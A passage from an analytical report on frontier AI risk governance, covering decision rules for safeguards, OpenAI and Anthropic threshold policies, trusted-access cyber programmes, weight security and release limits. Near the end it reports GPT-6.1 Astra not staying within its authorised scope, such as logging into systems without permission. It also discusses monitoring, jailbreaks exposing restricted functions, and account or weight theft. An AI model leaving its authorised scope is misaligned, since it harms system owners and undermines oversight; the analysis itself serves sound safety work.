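The rule is only as reliable as its values for L and r, and L is especially hard to estimate. Under OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition indicates the size of a catastrophe, but L also depends on the chance that somebody would cause one if the capability were present and unguarded.

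Suppose an attack would cause $200 billion of damage, and a measure costs $100 million and prevents 60% of the expected loss. If the chance of an attack is 1%, L is $2 billion and the break-even probability is about 0.08. If the chance is 0.1%, L falls to $200 million and the break-even probability rises to about 0.83. Nobody has enough experience of such attacks to tell 1% from 0.1% with confidence, so two careful analysts could agree about the model and still reach opposite decisions.

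An error in r can also change the decision. In the earlier example with L = 100 and p = 0.2, the measure is worth adopting if it prevents 60% of the loss but not if it prevents 40%, so a provider that overestimates its filter might choose a poor safeguard. If the filter turns out to be weak, the deployment may still be unsafe without it, so the provider should compare stronger measures, including not deploying.

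When the probabilities are too uncertain to use, a decision-maker can apply a strict precautionary rule, which doesn't need them, and choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss. With L = 100, that loss is 50 with the measure (40 in remaining harm and 10 in cost) and 100 without it, so the measure is the better choice under this rule. With L = 20, the losses are 18 and 20, and the measure is still the better choice. The precautionary rule is equivalent to the break-even rule with p set to 1.

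A minimax-regret rule is less strict. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the circumstances. The rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if capability absent | Regret if capability present | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, L = 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Do not adopt, L = 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt, L = 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
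| Do not adopt, L = 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rule favors adopting the measure at L = 100 but not at L = 20. In general, it favors adoption when rL is more than twice C, which is equivalent to setting p to one half. If L could be anywhere from 20 to 100, the largest regret occurs at L = 100, so the rule favors adoption.

Both rules ignore evidence about p, which is a serious weakness. If good tests had lowered the estimate of p to 0.01, both would still require spending 10 units at L = 100 to prevent an expected loss of 0.6. Their results also depend on the worst case that the analyst includes, and it is always possible to imagine a worse one. The rules make the most sense for decisions that a provider can't reverse, such as publishing weights, or for temporary measures while testing continues. A few weeks' delay is usually much less burdensome than a permanent restriction, and the test results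 may show whether the restriction is necessary.

### How providers act when the evidence is unclear

OpenAI came close to following the precautionary rule with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" judgement on 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, and announced it the next day. While testing continued, the company restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every agentic use of Astra, including in training and evaluation.

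OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of the new security standard, but its response was still narrower than what the Preparedness Framework prescribes once a model is known to be Critical. The framework's guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and some development continued under stricter controls.

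The evidence became firmer over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the benchmark's material in training, so it built another set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

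On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The decision rested on a written threshold and on attacks that demonstrably worked.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. By then, OpenAI had judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did not refuse the rest, so the case for release also depended on classifiers and monitoring. The 1 September announcement does not estimate the probability of severe harm with all the layers in place, so outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's judgement.

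OpenAI had also acted under doubt at its lower threshold. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applied the safeguards for a High model as a precaution, without having established that the model met the definition. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold in biology, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

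Precautionary ratings can weaken a provider's incentive to avoid declaring that it has reached a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's argument that its old Responsible Scaling Policy created this incentive, because reaching a higher threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. If a provider can adopt safeguards without first declaring a threshold crossed, it has less to gain from interpreting ambiguous test results in its own favour. The incentive doesn't disappear, because the safeguards still cost money.

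Anthropic took a similar approach to automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about misalignment risks, and it produced much of that analysis anyway.

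Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons thresholds distinguish between actors. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of these weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

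Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for classifiers, access controls for trusted users and continuing tests for jailbreaks. At CB-2, the company would extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses that could help a professional team. If the CB-2 finding were wrong, the main gap in protection would be requests that are of little use to a novice but valuable to such a team. A comparison with another company's model would not reveal that gap, so evaluators would have to test Opus 5.5 on the work that specialists do.

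### Clauses that depend on rivals' models

Some policies make a provider's safeguards depend partly on what other companies do. One reason is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond the risk other AI systems already pose. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking them in one place prevents less harm.

The break-even rule can account for this. Let s be the share of the prevented harm that attackers would cause anyway by switching to a rival's model. The measure prevents only r(1 − s) of the loss, so the break-even probability becomes C / (r(1 − s)L). With C = 10, r = 0.6 and L = 100, this probability rises from 0.17 when nobody can switch to 0.33 when s is 0.5 and 0.83 when s is 0.8.

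Mistakes about s can lead a provider to drop a measure worth keeping. Suppose p is 0.4 and a provider drops the measure because it believes s is 0.8. If the rival's model is actually no use to the attackers, the provider saves 10 units but gives up 24 units of expected protection. A benchmark ranking is a poor way to estimate s, because attackers' options also depend on the rival's safeguards and on who can get its model. A rival's high score matters more if the rival publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, than if it serves the model behind effective filters.

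Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The adjustment is limited to that area of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

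Press coverage at the time made the provision sound broader than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's release is not enough, because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats the conditions on confirmation, overall risk and stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so this wording may change.

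OpenAI would still have to compare models to meet these conditions. It would first have to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold. If an inflated benchmark score made a weaker model appear to have crossed it, OpenAI could lower its safeguards in response to a danger that the rival had not created. OpenAI would then have to show that its own protections remained stronger, which attack success rates cannot reliably do. If the judge's errors favoured its model, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to the rival's level and still appear better protected.

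The requirement to stay more protective limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third company that had no such rule. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. Each company's release might add little to the existing risk even as the total risk grew.

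Anthropic's clauses are about competition. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The promise to delay in its policy therefore depends on its competitors.

The promise applies when Anthropic has or is about to have what it calls a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed until it had one. But the promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", and the policy does not define how large that lead must be.

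A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Anthropic considers the second condition met, roughly, if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Since July, the policy has excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but other factors keep the overall rate of progress from rising.

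A mistaken ranking can undermine the promise to delay in two ways. If Anthropic wrongly believes it has a large lead, it may hold back while a rival with weaker safeguards moves ahead, which is the outcome the clause is supposed to prevent. If a rival's score on a favourable harness makes the companies look level, Anthropic is no longer obliged to delay, even though its model is just as dangerous as before.

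The burden of proof makes this second mistake more likely. The promise to delay applies only when there is clear evidence of a lead, which benchmarks often can't provide when the leading models are close. If the evidence is unclear, no delay is required. In a precautionary threshold decision, by contrast, doubt about a capability triggers stronger safeguards.

Another clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary. A single such competitor whose safeguards nobody can assess keeps this clause from applying. Neither promise to delay takes effect if several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

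Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. The policy partly guards against self-serving comparisons. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic relies on such an argument and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

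The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause when neither promise applies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. But a company can more easily end a pause it chose than one it promised under stated conditions.

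The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead uses comparison to reduce new assessment work. A provider can do less of it if a model is "similarly safe", meaning at least as safe as a reference model whose risks have already been assessed. The Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment follows similar reasoning, that repeating every expensive test on a slightly modified model may add little information.

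This kind of comparison is more reliable when the reference is the provider's own earlier model. The provider can run both in the same harness with the same budget, and it knows how they differ. Comparing a new model with a rival's brings back the problems of access, elicitation and scoring. If refusals or a weak harness lower the new model's score, a more dangerous model can appear about as safe as the reference and receive less scrutiny.

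Small errors could also accumulate. If each new model scored two points higher than the last, a difference within the margin of error, a provider could treat five successive models as similar even though the fifth was ten points above the original. Comparing each model with a fully assessed one would show the total increase.

Following the Code would not show that a provider's safeguards are sufficient. METR (2025) published a safety policy template drawn mainly from the Code's safety and security chapter, but said it did not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

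## Access controls

Access controls let a provider take account of who is making a request. A criminal and the engineer who maintains a server could ask for a working exploit against it in the same words, and a filter that checks only the text has to allow both requests or block both. In a trusted-access programme, the provider vets applicants and gives those it accepts functions that it withholds from the public.

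Anthropic (Project Glasswing), OpenAI (Daybreak) and Google (Fairwind) all ran restricted-access programmes for cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model.

### One request through Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. OpenAI reserves exploit development for the upper tier, Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. If an engineer at a hospital group needs a proof-of-concept exploit to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the group's own records server, her employer has to apply for Red.

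The hospital group describes its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use. OpenAI may ask for proof of identity, then considers the risk, the intended use and the group's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

To get Blue access for herself, the engineer would first need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the account holder when she signs in. OpenAI turns off passwords and emailed codes for these accounts. She would then have to pass an identity check. The process has become stricter since the programme began. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes a launch in February 2026 with automated identity checks, followed by extra tiers for people willing to prove they are defenders.

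After approval, an administrator at the hospital group still has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or internal projects, and the engineer has to turn it on for her request. What she gets then depends on the model, as these examples from OpenAI show. "Reduced refusals" means the model declines fewer security requests.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
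| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Some safeguards remain even in Red, so a filter may still block the engineer's request. If it does, she can send OpenAI the error message and a short description of the task.

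A reviewer needs a record of a user's requests to check that they match the work she was approved to do. If she was approved to test a hospital's systems, an exploit for its records server fits, but a scan of a bank's network doesn't. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store a customer's prompts and replies. A customer that has this arrangement and wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some checks can still run.

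The last step is revoking access. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to add a hardware key or lose access. In its overview of Daybreak, OpenAI forbids cyber abuse but doesn't explain there who investigates a suspected case, how fast it suspends the account or whether the user can appeal. Fast suspension matters because an agent can attack many systems in the time a person takes to read a complaint.

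### Whom to vet and what to unlock

Vetting a person lets the provider trace each request to somebody it can identify and ban, but an identity check doesn't show whether that person has permission to test a given server. An organisation can offer more evidence, such as a security team, past work and a contract that makes it answerable for its staff. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* includes background checks on an applicant's security history and its record of ethical operations.

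The provider then relies on the organisation to choose trustworthy employees. Google limits the choice to people on the organisation's internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Each employee must sign in individually, with a method that resists phishing, and the organisation must track who uses the model and how.

The provider must also decide whether to restrict a whole model or only certain functions. If it restricts the whole model, members of the public can't jailbreak it because they have no access to it. If it offers the model to everyone and unlocks certain functions only for vetted users, the public can use the model for ordinary work, but a successful jailbreak can expose the restricted functions. OpenAI uses both approaches. Anyone whose account includes GPT-6.2 Astra can use it with standard safeguards,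 but only an approved group can use GPT-6 Cyber.

| Programme | Who can get access | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more | Claude Mythos Preview, initially withheld from the public | Security requirements for new members |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reduced refusals on some general models | Identity check, and a hardware key for individuals |
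| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Reduced refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Fairwind | Governments, providers of essential services and security partners | Gemini's cyber models, and Argon without cyber guardrails | Background checks, tracking of staff use, no resale |

All three companies set their own criteria, although governments can influence the choice of customers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government, existing partners and the security industry before the programme grew. Google handles applications through its sales organisation. Applicants contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs anyone without one to become a customer.

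Some of the criteria for granting access concern benefit more than trust. An honest small software firm could be turned down in favor of a telephone company because fewer people depend on the small firm's code. That is a reasonable way to share limited access, but a provider also has an interest in pleasing large customers, and an applicant it turns away can't easily tell which reason led to the refusal. A provider could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria and explaining each refusal.

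### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic started by withholding a whole model from the public. When it launched Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and, according to Anthropic, more than 40 other organisations. In May it still hadn't released any model of that class to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models, and that a general release would follow once Anthropic had developed them.

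Anthropic later paired one model with two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable has stronger safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users. A capability test with the safeguards off can therefore inform decisions about both. The safeguards need separate tests, because Fable has to withstand attacks from anyone with an account, while the safe use of Mythos depends much more on vetting its users.

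Pairing Fable with Mythos makes Fable's safeguards more important than they would be on a weaker public model. A jailbreak that completely defeated them would give an unvetted user roughly the same help that a vetted user gets from Mythos. When only Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview, an attacker first needed one of their accounts or the weights. A provider considering a move from partner-only access to this pairing therefore needs to know how well the public version's filters work against determined attackers, which it cannot learn by vetting Mythos users.

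GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, poses a different vetting problem from cybersecurity models. The owner of a server can authorize an attack on it, and a provider can ask for proof. No one person can authorize research on a dangerous pathogen in the same way, so the provider has to judge the laboratory, its safety practices and the researcher's reasons for the work, which are harder to confirm from a document.

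### The companies' reasons for restricting access

Anthropic's main evidence was that, by the launch, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps including some who wouldn't deploy them safely, which was a reason to give defenders a head start. The argument for withholding Mythos Preview was that it could cause severe harm and that adequate safeguards didn't exist. This would have been just as true if a rival's model had been better.

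Anthropic's May update reports that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of writing exploits, and that XBOW, a security company, considered it a significant step up on XBOW's own benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier flatly rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details.

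If Schneier is right, the restriction prevents less harm, because attackers can get much of the same help elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. This is hard to settle because the restriction keeps most outside researchers from running Mythos Preview.

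OpenAI restricted Astra after its own tests led it to rate the model Critical in cybersecurity. Its rules in Daybreak also differ by model. As of November 2026, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or either version of Astra, though OpenAI was working on extending the change to the first Astra. None of these rules depends on how a competitor's model performs.

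Google gave a shorter explanation for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September 2026 and offered first to Fairwind members, in a version without cyber guardrails. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google considered a phased release necessary for safety at this level of capability and was still adjusting the guardrails with help from early testers. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

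Google's announcement included rankings against other companies' models, such as a tie for first place on CWE-bench, which tests how well a model fixes security flaws. Google used these rankings to advertise Argon, not to justify restricting it. To measure how well Argon finds flaws, Google relied on internal tests, including one in which Argon beat Google's own 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google also reported that Argon had found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed, but didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

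The restriction was brief. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, about two weeks after the first announcement. Google widened access to Fairwind at the same time. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, says the protections in the public version include checks on the request and its context, and monitoring of the model's reasoning as it works.

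Google opened Argon even though its assessment couldn't rule out that the model had reached several capability thresholds, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentator's review of the safety documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind among the mitigations, alongside training, filters and monitoring after launch. Two weeks is enough time to fix weaknesses that early testers report, but it gives defenders little time to repair what Argon helps them find.

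### What Glasswing's users found

In roughly the first month of Glasswing, Anthropic and its approximately 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The partners examined their own software and Anthropic published the total, but its update describes no outside check of that figure.

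While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers had to understand each flaw well enough to repair it, so the count doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. The comparison between versions is weaker evidence about the models, because Anthropic doesn't report whether Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

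Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 high or critical vulnerabilities. Anthropic arranged for six independent security firms to check these findings and handled a small number itself. Together they had assessed 1,752 by the time of the update.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
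| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |

Reviewers agreed that a flaw existed in 90.6% of the cases they assessed, but agreed about its severity in only 62.4%. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. That estimate is sound if the assessed cases resemble the rest, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

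Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious. Anthropic offers several explanations: many reports were recent, some maintainers patch without an announcement, and volunteers already have more reports than they can handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A severe bug takes two weeks to patch on average, so later counts should show whether the number was low mainly because the reports were recent.

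The unpatched flaws are also a risk. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it had not yet reported. Anyone who stole that list, or a partner's list of its own flaws, would have targets without needing to use Mythos Preview.

The results show that defenders benefited from access. They don't measure how much misuse the restriction prevented, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly. Some of the flaws might never have interested an attacker, and attackers might have found others with a public model. The programme's clearest example of an averted crime has the same limitation. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a fraudster broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This shows that the model helped a defender, but not that restricting access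 stopped a criminal from using it.

A provider could collect better evidence on misuse by counting rejected applicants whom investigators later link to crime, attempts by vetted users to attack systems outside their approved work, and real attacks that involved comparable public models. Anthropic's update includes none of these counts. They would still miss criminals who never applied, but would give some idea of who wants access and how often vetting fails.

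Glasswing's results mainly help estimate C, the cost of a restriction in the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, a cost of 10 units gave a break-even probability of 17%. If trusted access recovers enough legitimate use to cut the cost to 4 units, but leaks mean the restriction prevents only 50% of a loss of 100 instead of 60%, the break-even probability falls to 4 / (0.5 × 100), or 8%. Weaker evidence of danger can therefore justify a restriction that includes trusted access, provided that the vetting works. The number of bugs that partners find is evidence for the lower cost, but the 50% figure needs separate evidence.

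### False identities and stolen accounts

An attacker can try to enter a programme under a false identity. Forged documents may get past an automated check, and a criminal group can set up a company with a website and a plausible description of its work. A background check makes this harder because a new front company has no record of past customers. But a genuine start-up may not have one either, so a provider that demands a long history will turn away some honest applicants. Interviews and references from known customers can help with doubtful cases, but they slow decisions.

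An attacker who steals a vetted user's account doesn't need to apply for access. A hardware key protects against the usual trick, a fake sign-in page, because the key's response works only for the real website. Programs that connect to a model usually identify themselves with a secret string of characters, which a thief can copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI ties access to approved projects and accepts connections only from approved internet addresses, so a copied string fails from elsewhere. These measures don't help if the attacker has taken over the user's own computer.

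The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. With 200, about the size of Glasswing after its expansion, it is 87%. The 1% is an illustration, but a provider that quadruples a programme should expect failures even if it vets new members as carefully as the first ones. Anthropic's requirement that new members meet security standards addresses this risk.

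Account holders may also share access on purpose. A consultancy could pass its customers' requests through its own approved account, so the provider would serve people it had never vetted. OpenAI forbids resale and the use of Daybreak in products for outside customers, and Google bars Fairwind members from sharing or selling access. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for companies that want to build such products, in which its engineers help set up safeguards before launch. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, is a member.

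### Vetted users who misuse access

A user who passes every check can still attack a system without permission later, out of greed, under pressure or after changing employers. OpenAI permits Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test. The model can't verify this from a prompt, since anyone can claim to have permission.

Technical limits can enforce part of the rule. If the hospital's engineer can run the agent only against a list of the hospital's own addresses, she can't easily use it to attack a bank. This works when the provider or employer controls the agent's environment. She could still copy a finished exploit and use it elsewhere, so a tier that permits exploit development needs stricter vetting than one for reviewing code.

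Access controls depend partly on somebody reading the logs. Employers know which projects their staff are working on, and providers can see patterns across many customers, so each can notice things the other would miss. Google requires Fairwind organisations to track their employees' use. But an employer has less reason to report what it finds if the whole organisation could lose access as a result. The provider can encourage reporting by suspending the individual first, and the organisation only if it hid the problem.

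### Theft of the weights

None of these controls binds somebody who steals the weights, and Google DeepMind (2025) treats weight security as especially important for that reason.

RAND (2024), a research organisation, proposed five security levels for companies that hold the weights of frontier AI models. Each level is a set of measures designed to stop one class of attacker, from amateurs at the lowest level to the best-resourced state hackers at the highest. RAND identified 38 methods of attack and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with them. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance.

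The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the story, and neither company responded immediately, according to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

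According to Gupta, protection at about this level can deter cybercriminals and other attackers without state backing, but may not stop a sophisticated operation backed by a country such as China. If the rating is right, trusted access at these two companies is mainly a defence against criminals, amateurs and dishonest customers. A state that wanted Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber could try to steal the model instead of applying for access, and stricter identity checks would not prevent that. A provider that cites access controls in its case for a release should therefore say which attackers it expects them to stop.

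In 2024, RAND recommended several improvements, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to the weights and running programmes to detect insider threats. None was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought companies could achieve all of them within a year. Rosen's list for reaching a higher level of security includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing staff access. She acknowledged that these steps could slow model development. They would also conflict with some current practices, such as OpenAI's connection of internal models to the internet and its code repositories.

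RAND intended its levels as guidance, so a company doesn't have to reach any of them before it opens a trusted-access programme. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

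## Limits on release and use

A provider can also reduce risk by changing what it deploys, whoever the user is. It can switch off a function, keep an agent off the network or postpone a launch. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on China's open-weight AI, treats model release as a gradient. A provider can choose from many levels of access between a model that only its own staff use and one that anybody can download.

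### What each limit interrupts

A provider can lift any of these limits when the evidence improves, but the limits differ in what the provider can do if lifting one turns out to be a mistake.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | If lifting it was a mistake | Evidence for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The spread of a flaw that tests missed | The provider can shrink the group again | Enough use at the current stage to reveal serious failures |
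| Removed or reduced functions | Getting dangerous help | The provider can switch a hosted function off again | Filters that withstand strong attacks, or tests in which the function adds little danger |
| Limits on tools and network access | Reaching the target | The provider can cut the connection, but can't undo what the agent did | Determined attempts to misuse the wider access that fail |
| Rate and spending limits | Repeating an attack at scale | The provider can lower the cap again | Records showing that accounts at the cap do legitimate work |
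| Human approval | Turning a plan into an action | The provider can require approval again, but some actions are permanent | A long record without harmful proposals, from reviewers who catch planted ones |
| Withheld weights | Running the model without filters or logs | Nobody can recall the copies | Tests of the bare model, including after retraining, that leave a wide margin of safety |
| Delay | All outside use | The provider can withdraw a hosted model | A repaired model that passes the tests it failed |
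| Withdrawal | Further use of a hosted model | The provider can withdraw it again | A known cause, a repair and a fresh test |

A staged release can reveal a problem only if the early users run into it. Suppose the provider of the software-maintenance agent starts with a few customers, who run 1,000 sessions. If the agent damages a server once in every 10,000 sessions, the chance that this trial reveals the fault is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions. Early customers are also unlikely to attack the agent, so a first month without incidents is little evidence of what a criminal could get it to do, and the provider still has to pay skilled people to attack it.

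A provider can block a function in its hosted service or weaken the underlying skill in the model itself. A block takes minutes to reverse but has no effect on copies that other people run. A weakened skill stays weak in a downloaded copy until somebody retrains the model to restore it. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. This also hinders defenders, who need many of the same skills. A provider that relies on weakening a skill should have a team try to restore it and report how much work that took.

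Rate and spending limits slow an attacker down. If each attempt costs $50 and 10% of attempts succeed, a cap of $200 a day on each account allows four attempts, with a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker with 20 accounts can make 80 attempts a day and expect eight successes, so the cap needs to be combined with identity checks. The cap is mainly useful because it gives a monitor more time to notice an attack before it reaches many systems.

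Human approval helps when the agent itself goes wrong, provided that the person approving can see what the agent is about to do and has time to think about it. It does nothing against a criminal user, who would approve the attack. Somebody who gets 300 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. The provider can reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or using new credentials, and occasionally insert a harmful request to check that reviewers refuse it.

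A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but users keep whatever the model has already written for them, including exploits. Customers who built products on the model also lose access at once. If the provider has an older version ready for them, it will be under less pressure to leave a faulty model running.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after judging it Critical in cybersecurity, and limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

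The evidence about GPT-6 Astra concerned its skill at hacking. In OpenAI's tests, the model turned recent browser flaws into working attacks and took control of a hardened operating system. An ordinary criminal has to ask for such an attack, and a request for an exploit usually looks different from a request for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI could therefore try to withhold the dangerous function and release the rest.

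GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was behaviour outside its scope, the set of systems and actions that its user had authorised. An agent that is asked to repair one server and logs in to a second without permission has left its scope, even if the repair works. This can happen during almost any task that involves tools, so OpenAI had no single function to remove. Vetting customers wouldn't have solved the problem either, because an honest request can lead to the breach. A version without tools would have had few ways to leave its scope, but would also have been far less useful as an agent.

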